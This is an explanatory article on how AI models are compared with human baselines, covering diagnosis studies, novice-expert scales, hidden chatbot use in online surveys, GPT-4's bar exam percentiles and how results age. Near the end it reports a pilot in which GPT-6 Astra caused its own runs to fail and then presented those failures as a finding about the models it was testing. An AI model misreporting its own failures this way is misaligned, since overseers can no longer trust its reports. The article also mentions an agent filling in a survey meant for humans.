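Blinding matters most when scores depend on judgement, as they did here, because a grader who knows that a model wrote a list of diagnoses may score it more harshly or more generously. The researchers used software to extract the diagnoses from each reply, spell out abbreviations and present every list in the same format. An emergency physician compared 100 of the reformatted lists with the originals and found one error.

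The graders also guessed whether each list came from a person or a model. One was right for 15.2% of the lists and the other for 3.1%, and Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the blinding had worked. These low percentages are misleading because they count "can't tell" as a wrong answer. The first grader chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed on the other 16.4%. More than nine in ten of those guesses were correct, whereas random guessing would give about half. The second grader guessed on 5.6% of the lists, and about half of those guesses were correct.

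One grader could recognise some of the lists. If the recognisable lists were spread evenly, about 12 of o1's 76 lists at triage would be among them. Bias would have to change the result for most of those 12 to create a lead of nine patients, and the other grader would have to agree to the changes. Imperfect blinding therefore probably explains little of the lead.

### What outside experts made of the study

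Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that the evaluation was methodologically "exemplary", citing its many physician baselines, validated scoring and blinded comparison on real patients. Carneiro called the paper excellent and thought it the first to show such performance convincingly. The study deserves much of this praise, but no single comparison in it has all of these strengths. Nearly all of its hundreds of physicians are historical controls, and the blinded comparison on real patients includes only two physicians.

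The experts disagree more about what the results mean. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang (2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*) that the models' diagnostic ability is not just an artefact of tidy written cases, because it holds with real clinical data. Faisal objects that the cases were prepared for teaching and that real data are messier, but this objection doesn't apply to the emergency records on which Rodman bases his claim. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, went further than Rodman, telling Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*) that the technology was quite accurate and "possibly ready for prime time", but that nobody yet knew how to use it to improve care.

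In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Panthagani (2026) disputes the headlines about the study. Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out that the study tested internists and no emergency physicians. Internists rarely have to diagnose from a triage note, and they did as well as the model at admission, the stage they know best. The study therefore provides no evidence that o1 is better than emergency physicians. NPR changed its headline and issued a correction.

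Panthagani also argues that the score measures the wrong thing, because an emergency physician's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. With only five places on the list, a good emergency physician would include a rare heart problem ahead of common heartburn, and would lose marks whenever the patient turned out to have heartburn. She would prefer to know how often the model misses deadly conditions.

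In 18 of the teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured what proportion of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in each list, which is similar to the measure Panthagani considers most useful. At triage, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the physicians' lists included. The evidence that the model outperforms physicians is therefore weaker on this measure than on overall accuracy.

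Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticises the study for not analysing where the model fails, for example with elderly patients or those who don't speak English. That analysis would be valuable, but o1 missed the diagnosis of only 25 patients at triage, too few to compare several groups. Carneiro objects to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in the press release, because the task was to give a second opinion from written notes. He and Rodman seem to largely agree on the data. Both say that the model diagnosed well from text, and neither thinks it is ready to replace doctors.

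### Physicians without references or colleagues

In June 2025, Microsoft announced a much larger gap on published cases from the same journal. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 cases into step-by-step encounters. The participant, a person or an AI system, starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model holds the full case and reveals only what the participant asks for. Each test has a price, and the participant decides when to stop and name a diagnosis.

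Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model act as a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and check one another's reasoning. It raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points. King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO performed best with OpenAI's o3 model, solving 85.5% of the cases. Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain, with 5 to 20 years of experience, averaged 20% on the cases they completed.

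The physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. King and Nori, who work at Microsoft, say this restriction was meant to allow a fair comparison with "raw human performance". That is partly reasonable, because a physician who can search the web may find the published case itself, and one who can use an AI tool is no longer a purely human baseline.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy object in *AI vs doctors* that the resources the physicians were not allowed to use define modern medical practice. They add that 21 generalists are too few to represent physicians, and that the journal selects its cases because they are unusual and difficult. The restriction also applied only to the physicians. Each physician worked alone, while the system simulated a panel, and a model's training on vast amounts of text gives it some of what a physician would look up. Physicians have also learned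 from textbooks, but they do not expect to remember every rare disease, because they can look it up.

A later version of the study, which *Science* published in October 2026, gives some idea of how much the restriction mattered. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that generalists who could consult reference materials solved 36% of the cases, compared with 83% for Microsoft's system. Park (박, 2026) gives 22% for generalists without references in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네*. If the two groups of physicians were otherwise similar, textbooks and web searches raised their score by 14 points and reduced the system's lead from 61 points to 47. The objection was therefore justified, but the restriction accounts for less than a quarter of the original gap.

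The cases are published, so contamination may be a problem here too. Park reports that the system also did better than physicians, 80% to 47%, on records of patients admitted through American emergency rooms. Memorizing the journal's cases would not by itself explain that result.

The physicians in the comparison still worked without colleagues, although specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. King and Nori write that no single physician could cover the whole series. A rheumatologist might quickly recognise a disease that a family doctor has never seen.

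A study that bars generalists from using references tests whether the system can diagnose rare diseases better than a generalist working from memory. If the study allows references, it addresses the more practical question of whether a patient with a puzzling illness would get a better diagnosis from the system than from one generalist in an ordinary office. A hospital that already refers such patients to specialists would need to compare the system with those specialists, working together as they normally do.

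A clinic that wants to give its physicians an AI tool needs a different kind of study, one that randomly assigns physicians to have access to the tool or not. The two GPT-4 trials used this design. On the six unpublished cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but physicians who could use it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of those who could not.

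## Comparisons that include both novices and experts

Testing novices as well as experts lets researchers compare a model's lead over experts with the gap between the two groups. Without scores from untrained people, a model's ten-point lead over physicians is hard to interpret, because it may equal most of that gap or only a small part of it. Novice scores can also reveal a problem with the test. If novices score almost as high as experts, the test probably requires little expertise, and a high score is poor evidence that a model has any.

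### A scale from novice to expert

If novices average $N$, experts average $E$ and the model scores $M$, the model's position between them is

$$\frac{M-N}{E-N}$$

A model's position is 0 if it scores at the novices' level and 1 if it scores at the experts'. In the hypothetical study of rental contracts, the students average 5.9, the lawyer 9.2 and the model 6.4. The model scores 0.5 points above the students and the lawyer scores 3.3 points above them, so the model's position is 0.5/3.3, or 0.15, which is much closer to the students than to the lawyer.

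The model's position depends heavily on who represents each group. If Student B were the only novice, the model's position would rise to 0.33. If Student A were the only novice, it would be −0.17, which is below novice level. When the two groups have similar averages, a small error in either average can change the model's position a lot.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this kind of scale to test how well models design experiments in AI research. Its zero point is a deliberately weak solution written by the researchers, so nobody knows whether a human novice would score 0.1 or 0.6. Its upper point is the best attempt by at least two experts on each task, which is a higher standard than the average expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored above this point. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15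 to 4.37).

Comparing novices with experts can't show what training does, because researchers don't randomly assign people to be experts. Experts may also be older than the novices, earn more, care more about the result or have less recent practice at exams. The gap between the groups will understate the value of expertise if the novices are students who sit multiple-choice tests every term and the experts last took one 20 years ago. It will overstate that value if the novices are crowd workers hurrying through items for a few cents each. Researchers can still report how a model performs relative to these particular groups, but the other differences between the groups undermine a claim that the model's lead over novices is equivalent to, say, five years of training.

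### Who counts as a novice or an expert

A novice has little or no training or experience in the task, and an expert has enough to do it to a professional standard. Researchers usually sort participants by years of work, qualifications or a screening quiz, and the choice of criterion can change who is in each group.

Years of experience are easy to record but may be a poor measure of the skill being studied. MeasuringU, a usability research company, had four of its staff watch a video of someone booking a restaurant table online and list the problems that person had. One evaluator had more than 40 years' experience, and the other three had less than a year each. Together they found nine problems, of which the senior evaluator found six. The rates of agreement between pairs imply that the juniors found five, seven and eight. On this task, years of experience would be a poor way to define the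 expert end of a scale, though one video can't show that experience is useless.

Qualifications and work history have a similar weakness, because they may come from a neighbouring field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks anyone reporting an "expert" baseline to state the experts' specific domain. Qualifications and work history are also often self-reported. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) hired ten freelance designers as expert usability evaluators based on a survey about their past work. Eight of the ten had completed more than four projects of the relevant kind, and the group rated its familiarity with the method at 4.3 out of 5.

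Researchers can use a quiz to sort participants into novices and experts, which measures the skill directly. But if the quiz resembles the test, a gap between the groups' test scores is almost guaranteed. Some of the top scorers on the quiz will also have been lucky and will do worse on the test. It seems better to define the groups by training and then use a short quiz to check that they differ in skill.

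People can also be novices in one respect and experienced in another. The novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. However, some had experience testing and prompting language models, which is a considerable advantage in a study of how much models help. One participant also mentioned past laboratory work in their notes.

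### Novices with and without models on biology questions

To measure how much models help novices, Zhang and colleagues compared novices who could use several models with novices who had only the internet. The models, all from 2025, included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, did the long coding tasks, generally one task each in a single condition. The researchers also included scores for models alone and, on four of the eight benchmarks, for experts without models.

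Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

The order of the groups changed from one benchmark to the next. The table compares some of the groups on six of them.

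| Benchmark | Scores, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| HPCT | Novices with models 41.3%, models alone 41.1% (average), experts 31.0%, novices without models 10.4% |
| VCT | Novices with models 27.7%, experts 22.2%, novices without models 5.1% |
| MBCT | Models alone 49.2%, experts 32.5%, novices with models 25.3% |
| LAB-Bench | Models alone 60.5%, novices with models 42.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Novices with models 27.8%, best model alone 21.1%, average model alone 10.7% |
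| Long-Form Virology | Novices without models 58.2%, novices with models 53.4% (not a significant difference) |

A study that used only HPCT would have concluded that novices with a model outperform experts. A study that used only MBCT would have concluded that experts outperform novices with a model, and that these novices perform much worse than the models do alone.

Some of these reversals have ordinary explanations. On Long-Form Virology, the researchers gave every participant a key research paper, which left less for the models to add. The models working alone had to find the literature themselves, and two of them refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero. Because of a mistake in the participants' instructions, three of the ten scoring criteria on one part applied only to the models. The people's scores are therefore not comparable with the models'. On Humanity's Last Exam,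 a few participants found the questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early. The sample had only 18 questions, so five right answers would give a score of 27.8%.

The experts' position is the least certain part of the table because they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas novices could spend up to an hour and a half on the same multiple-choice sets. On the scale from novice to expert, where 1.0 is expert level, models alone reach 1.5 on HPCT. If the experts had scored 41% with more time, the models would have been at 1.0.

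The comparison between novices with models and experts without them also varies both expertise and access to a model. It supports the claim that a novice with a model can match an expert without one. The researchers would have needed a group of experts with models to test whether expertise still matters when everyone has a model. The effect of models on novices is better supported because Zhang and colleagues controlled who had access, but the novice scores on every written and multiple-choice benchmark come from the same ten people, too few to represent novices in general.

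### Tutors answering the same students

In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) analysed replies to 296 school mathematics dialogues in which a student had made a mistake. Expert tutors and seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, replied to all 296, but novice tutors replied to only 76. Human annotators judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. Each of these four criteria was scored 2 for yes, 1 for "to some extent" and 0 for no, for a maximum of 8.

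Some mistakes are easier to respond to than others, so the researchers compared each reply's rating with the average for replies to the same student. Experts were clearly above average and novices clearly below, which is some evidence that the ratings measure teaching skill. The stronger models came close to the experts, and the small model Phi-3 did about as badly as the novices. The experts had their greatest relative advantage in telling the student what to do next.

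The averages still cover different dialogues. If the other tutors happened to do especially well on the 76 dialogues the novices answered, the novices would look worse than they are. Comparing all the groups on only those 76 would remove this doubt.

The models also wrote much longer and more polite replies than the experts, while the novices wrote shorter ones. If annotators give higher marks to long or polite replies regardless of their content, the ratings will overstate the quality of the models' replies and understate that of the novices' replies.

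Abdulsalam and Aroyehun used a regression to look for links between each measured feature of a reply and its rated quality. The regression compared replies to the same student and held the other measured features constant. The table gives the change in rated quality for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature of the reply | Change in rated quality | 95% confidence interval |
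|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.07 | −0.13 to +0.26 |
| Politeness | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.06 |
| Varied vocabulary | +0.65 | +0.53 to +0.77 |
| Pressing the student for accuracy | +0.59 | +0.47 to +0.70 |

The results show no sign that annotators rewarded politeness. If anything, polite replies did slightly worse, perhaps because some praised the student without correcting the mistake. The result for length is less conclusive, because the interval is compatible with a modest bonus for longer replies. The politeness scores are also rough. They came from a program that, even on the 50 replies it rated most and least polite, ranked a polite reply above an impolite one only 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

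Vocabulary is a more likely source of bias. It had one of the strongest links with rated quality, and the models used a wider vocabulary than the experts, who used a wider one than the novices. The annotators may have been impressed by fluent writing. But fuller explanations also tend to use more varied words, so the higher ratings may have been deserved. The regression can't separate these possibilities, so adjusting the scores for length or vocabulary could remove real differences in teaching along with any bias.

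Researchers could test whether style alone changes the ratings by writing a shorter version and a blunter version of one reply, keeping the guidance the same, and showing each version to different annotators. Specific questions, such as whether the reply locates the mistake, are probably less prone to this bias than a request for an overall impression.

### Problems that the model found and the experts missed

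Annotators can rate tutors' replies one by one because they all answer the same student, but a usability evaluation produces a list of problems, and no one knows in advance how many there are. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 and their freelance experts look through screenshots of two phone apps, one for finding a flat to rent and one for learning a language, for violations of ten well-known design principles, such as keeping users informed about what the app is doing. Five experts examined each app.

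To score the lists, the researchers combined every problem reported by GPT-4, the experts and five trained research assistants. They removed duplicates and decided together which problems were real.

| | Rental app | Language app |
|---|---|---|
| Problems judged real | 133 | 113 |
| Found by GPT-4 | 97 (73%) | 87 (77%) |
| Found by at least one of five experts | 76 (57%) | 71 (63%) |
| Found by the average expert | 24 (18%) | 19.4 (17%) |
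| GPT-4's reports judged not to be problems | 43 | 52 |
| Experts' reports judged not to be problems | 6 | 3 |

If GPT-4 found a problem that all five experts missed, and the researchers agreed it was real, it counted as a success for GPT-4 and a failure for the experts. This is fairer than treating the experts' list as complete, which would count every new discovery as an error. But the result depends on the researchers' judgement, and they do not mention hiding whether GPT-4 or an expert had reported each problem. If they had wrongly accepted more than 21 of GPT-4's extra problems on the rental app, or more than 16 on the language app, the experts would have been ahead. They were not especially lenient, since they rejected about a third of what GPT-4 reported.

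The percentages in the first rows of the table measure recall, the share of real problems that an evaluator finds. Precision is the share of an evaluator's reports that are real. Across both apps, GPT-4's precision was 66% (184 of 279 reports) and the experts' was 94% (147 of 156). The instructions may explain part of the differences in recall and precision. GPT-4's prompt required at least two problems for each of the ten principles on each of four tasks per app, or at least 80 reports per app. The sample instructions for the experts set no minimum. A minimum makes a list longer, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Of the 14 most severe problems, the experts found ten and GPT-4 found nine.

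Zhong and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 evaluation over three months in 2024, using two accounts. GPT-4 found an average of 69.6% of the real problems on the rental app and 74.9% on the language app, with standard deviations of less than two points. That put it about 12 points ahead of the pooled experts on each app, a somewhat smaller lead than in the original run but too large to attribute to variation between runs. Repeating the evaluation doesn't test whether the researchers were right about which problems were real. Two other models did about as well as the pooled experts on the rental app and slightly worse on the language app, so GPT-4's lead doesn't extend to models in general.

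The study by Zhong and colleagues had no novices. Older research they cite found that three to five specialists together uncover 74% to 87% of problems, and five non-experts about 50%. Their own experts uncovered 57% and 63%, which is closer to the non-experts' result in the older research. These experts may have been weaker evaluators, or GPT-4's contributions may have lengthened the list of known problems and so lowered everyone's percentage. Because of this second possibility, a novice score from an older study can't simply be reused in a new one.

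A small MeasuringU study shows how much can depend on problems that models report but the human list omits. ChatGPT and Gemini each analyzed the same restaurant video four times. Across all runs, the two models together found six of the nine problems on the human list and reported 11 others. Scott writes in *AI Found One Real Bug* that MeasuringU later reviewed those 11 and found that only one was a real problem, seven were false alarms, and three described events that never happened.

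| Treatment of the 11 extra reports | Real problems | Found by the four people | Found by the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Accept all | 20 | 45% | 85% |
| Accept the one confirmed on review | 10 | 90% | 70% |

The same reports can be used to show the models 40 points ahead of the people or 33 points behind them. After the review, the people lead by 20 points, although MeasuringU's own senior evaluator decided which of the human reports were real.

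Researchers can also ask outside experts to judge the reports. In LSU's *Can AI Spot Problems with Apps’ User Interface Design Better than Users?* (2026), 15 professional developers judged whether the problems that GPT-4o found on 15 app screens were real. This measures the model's precision but can't show what the model missed. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compares four usability specialists with two models and covers both precision and missed problems. The models found many new defects but also raised more false alarms.

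### Participants who secretly use a model

Unless a study says otherwise, its human baseline should measure people working without a model, but participants recruited online can easily paste the questions into a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short opinion survey about drones in mid-2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, mainly repeated copying and pasting and participants' admissions. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot. Researchers who recruited novices on one platform and experts on the other could mistake this difference in chatbot use for a difference in skill.

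Other estimates also vary widely, partly because nobody knows for certain who used a model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This figure is best read as an upper limit on model use, since people also copy and paste for other reasons. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had noticed answers written by models.

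The simplest precaution is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from four of 50 participants to none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Asking may also give some participants the idea of using AI. On Mechanical Turk, where the researchers disabled copy and paste, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

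Logging keystrokes and pasted text catches people who move answers from a chatbot into the form, but it may miss AI agents that fill in surveys by themselves. In February 2026 tests, Claude's browser agent typed without triggering the usual keyboard events. When the instructions asked for human answers, Claude's agent declined to complete the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30.

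Zhang and colleagues used stronger controls in the biology study. They logged all use of models on their own platform, gave the benchmarks code names and told the novices without models to avoid Google's AI summaries. Most of the people who answered the written questions were on-site staff paid by the hour. Because they got no bonus for good answers, they had much less reason to cheat, but also somewhat less reason to try hard. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that participants used models outside the platform.

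Secret use usually makes people and models look more alike. Suppose people's true accuracy is $h$, the model's is $m$, and a share $q$ of participants submit the model's answers as their own. The observed gap is then

$$m - \big[(1-q)h + qm\big] = (1-q)(m-h)$$

Suppose novices would score 50% on their own and the model scores 90%. If 40% of the novices secretly submit the model's answers, the novice average rises to 66%, and the model's measured lead shrinks from 40 points to 24. If the model is worse than people, secret use lowers the human score and shrinks the measured human lead.

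Secret use of the model by novices exaggerates the model's position on the scale from novice to expert if it is better than experts, and understates it if the model falls between the two groups. If honest novices score 50%, honest experts 80% and the model 90%, the model's true position is 40/30, or 1.33. When secret use raises the novice score to 66%, the position becomes 24/14, or 1.71, because the gap between novices and experts shrinks proportionally more than the model's lead over novices. For a model that scores 70%, secret use raises the novice score only to 58%, and the position falls from 20/30, or 0.67, to 12/22, or 0.55.

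In the biology study, any secret use of models by the novices assigned to work without them would have made the models' benefit look smaller than it was. Such use can't have been very common on VCT, where these novices scored 5.1% and novices with models scored 27.7%. If secret users did as well as open ones, they supplied at most 18% of the answers in the group without models.

The formula assumes that participants who secretly use a model submit its answers unchanged, but some don't. Xu and Malkin's survey included an easy multiple-choice question to check that participants had read a paragraph. All three chatbots they tried answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected model users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Perhaps the suspected users asked a chatbot only for the written answers and answered the rest carelessly. On a multiple-choice test, such participants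 would lower the human score and exaggerate a model's lead.

Excluding everyone suspected of using a language model can introduce another bias. Suspected model answers were longer and more polished than the rest, so a researcher who removes answers because they read like a chatbot's may also remove the best human writers. It is safer to decide exclusions before scoring, based on logged behaviour, and researchers can report the human score both with and without the suspected participants.

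## Re-analyses, pooled results and how far a finding generalises

Researchers can change a study's conclusion without retesting the model, by comparing its score with those of a different group of people. In the best-documented example, GPT-4's rank on the American bar exam fell from the top tenth of candidates to about the middle with the same score.

### GPT-4 on the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, and most of these states require 270 to pass.

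The score came from Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam and documented their method in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. The percentile had much weaker support. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. In a footnote to an early draft, Katz and colleagues said that a chart from a recent exam would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. A critic later re-analysed the claim and found that the best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which used to publish them for a similar exam. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

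Candidates can sit the exam in February or July. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile. About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeat takers, so the critic next estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time takers.

"Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance" had no percentile chart for first-time test takers, so it assumed that their scores follow a normal curve. Their official average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. If the written half has the same average, the whole exam averages 287.6. The paper inferred the spread of scores from New York's pass rate and put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile, which implies a standard deviation of about 34 points.

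On that curve, about 30% of first-time takers score below 270. Removing them gives GPT-4's rank among those who passed. If $F(x)$ is the share of first-time takers who score below $x$, the rank is

$$\frac{F(298)-F(270)}{1-F(270)} \approx \frac{0.62-0.30}{1-0.30} \approx 0.46$$

The critic's detailed results give the 45th percentile, but the summary of the paper gives the 48th. The lower figure fits the assumptions better.

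| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

OpenAI's phrase "test takers" fits the July candidates best, so the 68th percentile is the fairest correction of its claim. The last row is the relevant comparison for a claim that GPT-4 matches lawyers, but it is an imperfect guide to lawyers' ability because candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark.

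The 15th-percentile estimate for GPT-4 is probably too low. To calculate it, the critic removed everyone who scored below 135 (half the pass mark) on the written half. But candidates pass on their total score, so some who passed scored below 135 there and made up for it on the multiple-choice half. Including them would raise GPT-4's rank.

The critic also doubted GPT-4's written score of 140. Official graders are trained, follow a detailed marking guide and first mark 30 practice essays so that they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues, some of whom are lawyers, instead compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. At first they also knew which answers came from GPT-4. If the true written score was nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on the written half.

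Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that such grading varies. They had also given blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own. They argued that, given these checks, an error large enough to turn the pass into a fail was unlikely. The critic largely accepts this, because GPT-4 scored 28 points above the pass mark. The finding that GPT-4 passed is therefore much more secure than any of the percentiles.

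GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in 50 new trials, nearly matching the 75.7% in the original trials, and temperature made no significant difference. The prompt had a larger effect. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. These scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers. Many candidates score close to GPT-4, so a moderate change in its accuracy shifts its percentile considerably.

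### Pooling 83 studies of diagnosis

A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies, so it may depend less on any one study's choice of people and prompts. A 2025 meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 83 studies of medical diagnosis by generative AI models, from June 2018 to June 2024. The models' overall accuracy was 52.1% (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%).

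| Physicians | Their lead over the models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Takita and colleagues found that the models did significantly worse than experts. Their result for non-experts is compatible with a lead of about 15 points for either side, and they did not set out to test equivalence, so it does not show that models and non-experts performed equally well.

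Of the 83 pooled studies, 63 (76%) were rated as having a high risk of bias. The main reasons were small sets of test cases and unknown training data, which made it impossible to rule out that the models had already seen the cases. Pooling reduces the random error from small samples, but it doesn't remove a bias that many of the studies share, such as the higher model scores that contamination would produce.

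The narrow interval around 52.1% also hides how much the studies differ. It corresponds to a standard error of about 2.6 points. If each of the 83 studies contributed one result with equal weight, the results must have had a standard deviation of about $2.6 \times \sqrt{83}$, or 23 points. This rough calculation suggests that a new study could easily report 30% or 75% even if the models had not changed. Because the interval describes the average of past studies, it can't be used to predict what a particular hospital would find.

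Some of that spread comes from mixing old and new models. The 83 studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most often. Suppose 60 studies find that an old model is 45% accurate and 20 find that its successor is 73% accurate. The pooled accuracy is 52%, which matches neither model. If researchers then publish 20 more studies of the successor with the same result, the average rises to 56%, although neither model has improved. A hospital therefore can't rely on an average over every model released since 2018 to estimate the accuracy of the one it buys.

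Pooled results will also exaggerate the difference between experts and students if most studies of an old model recruit experts and most studies of its successor recruit students. Separate results for each model are more useful. Takita and colleagues report that several models scored slightly above non-experts, though not significantly. All of these models predate o1-preview, the model in most of the *Science* experiments with physicians, so the pooled figures neither confirm nor contradict that study.

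### How results age

Even a result for one clearly identified model may be weak evidence about current models. *Humans are Still Better than ChatGPT* (Koubaa, Qureshi and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 102 problems from IEEEXtreme, a 24-hour programming contest for students. ChatGPT averaged 9.06 points in Python, 11.46 in Java and 7.67 in C++, all far below the human average of 44.5.

That average came from the contest's website, which reports scores for teams of up to three students, so the study compared ChatGPT with groups rather than individual programmers. The website gave no separate averages for each language, so the study used 44.5 for all three. ChatGPT had up to seven tries at each problem, with the error messages from its failed programs as feedback, but still scored zero in 72% of cases. None of these details could plausibly have reversed the result at the time.

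Koubaa and colleagues gave six of the problems to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was then new. GPT-3.5 averaged 10.8 points, GPT-4 28.3 and the human teams 59.1. These results are weak evidence of how quickly the gap might close, because nearly all of GPT-4's gain came from a single problem, on which GPT-3.5 scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 100.

In September 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of another student contest, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best student team solved 11. The problems and teams were different, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models improved, but the 2023 finding no longer describes the leading models.

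Other results have become dated within months. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, reported little evidence that models learn from experience when they play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has observed frontier models playing better than the median human on average and occasionally as well as the top humans. The newer result doesn't refute the finding about learning, because a model can play well without having improved through practice. However, the July result is no longer a sign that models play badly.

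The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 real freelance projects, in which human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with that of a paid professional. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index launched and on 16.1% eight months later. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer models also had better software for using tools and managing long tasks. The gain therefore can't all be due to the models.

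Eight months is a short delay for academic publishing. *Science* published the study of physicians 19 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Preprints shorten the delay, but journalists often report on the journal version and describe its findings as new.

Later models tend to be more capable, so a finding that a model does better than people will probably hold for its successors, while a finding that it does worse may be out of date by the next release. A later model can still do worse than an older one if new safety restrictions make it refuse work that the older one did, or if the developer traded some accuracy for speed or lower cost.

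Developers can also change the system behind a product name. "ChatGPT" has referred to many models, and people who use the website may not know which one they are using. Researchers who use the programming interface can often choose a dated version, but nobody can repeat the experiment once the developer withdraws that version. Open-weight models avoid both problems because researchers can keep a copy.

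Even within a single test, results under one model's name can come from two models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an evaluation of Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. Safeguards flagged some science questions as biology or cybersecurity, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through the task. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so anyone who read only the replies would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. The evaluators reported one set of results for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and another that included the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over.

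Not every study that repeats a test over time finds a change. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on usability problems over three months in 2024 and found nearly the same performance throughout. This result is reassuring for GPT-4 on that task, but three months is much shorter than the usual delay before publication.

### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Two models with almost the same overall score can still differ greatly on a particular job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on work that Epoch's staff do, and people graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

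An index can hide such differences because strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows this for the previous versions of the two models.

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics index. A company that needs a model for programming would choose the wrong one if it looked only at the overall scores, though a three-point gap may matter little in practice.

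The hand-graded scores also need careful interpretation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in the previous round. Their work met 65% of the items on the grading lists, which does not mean that they could do 65% of the job. None of the work was good enough to use without correction. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

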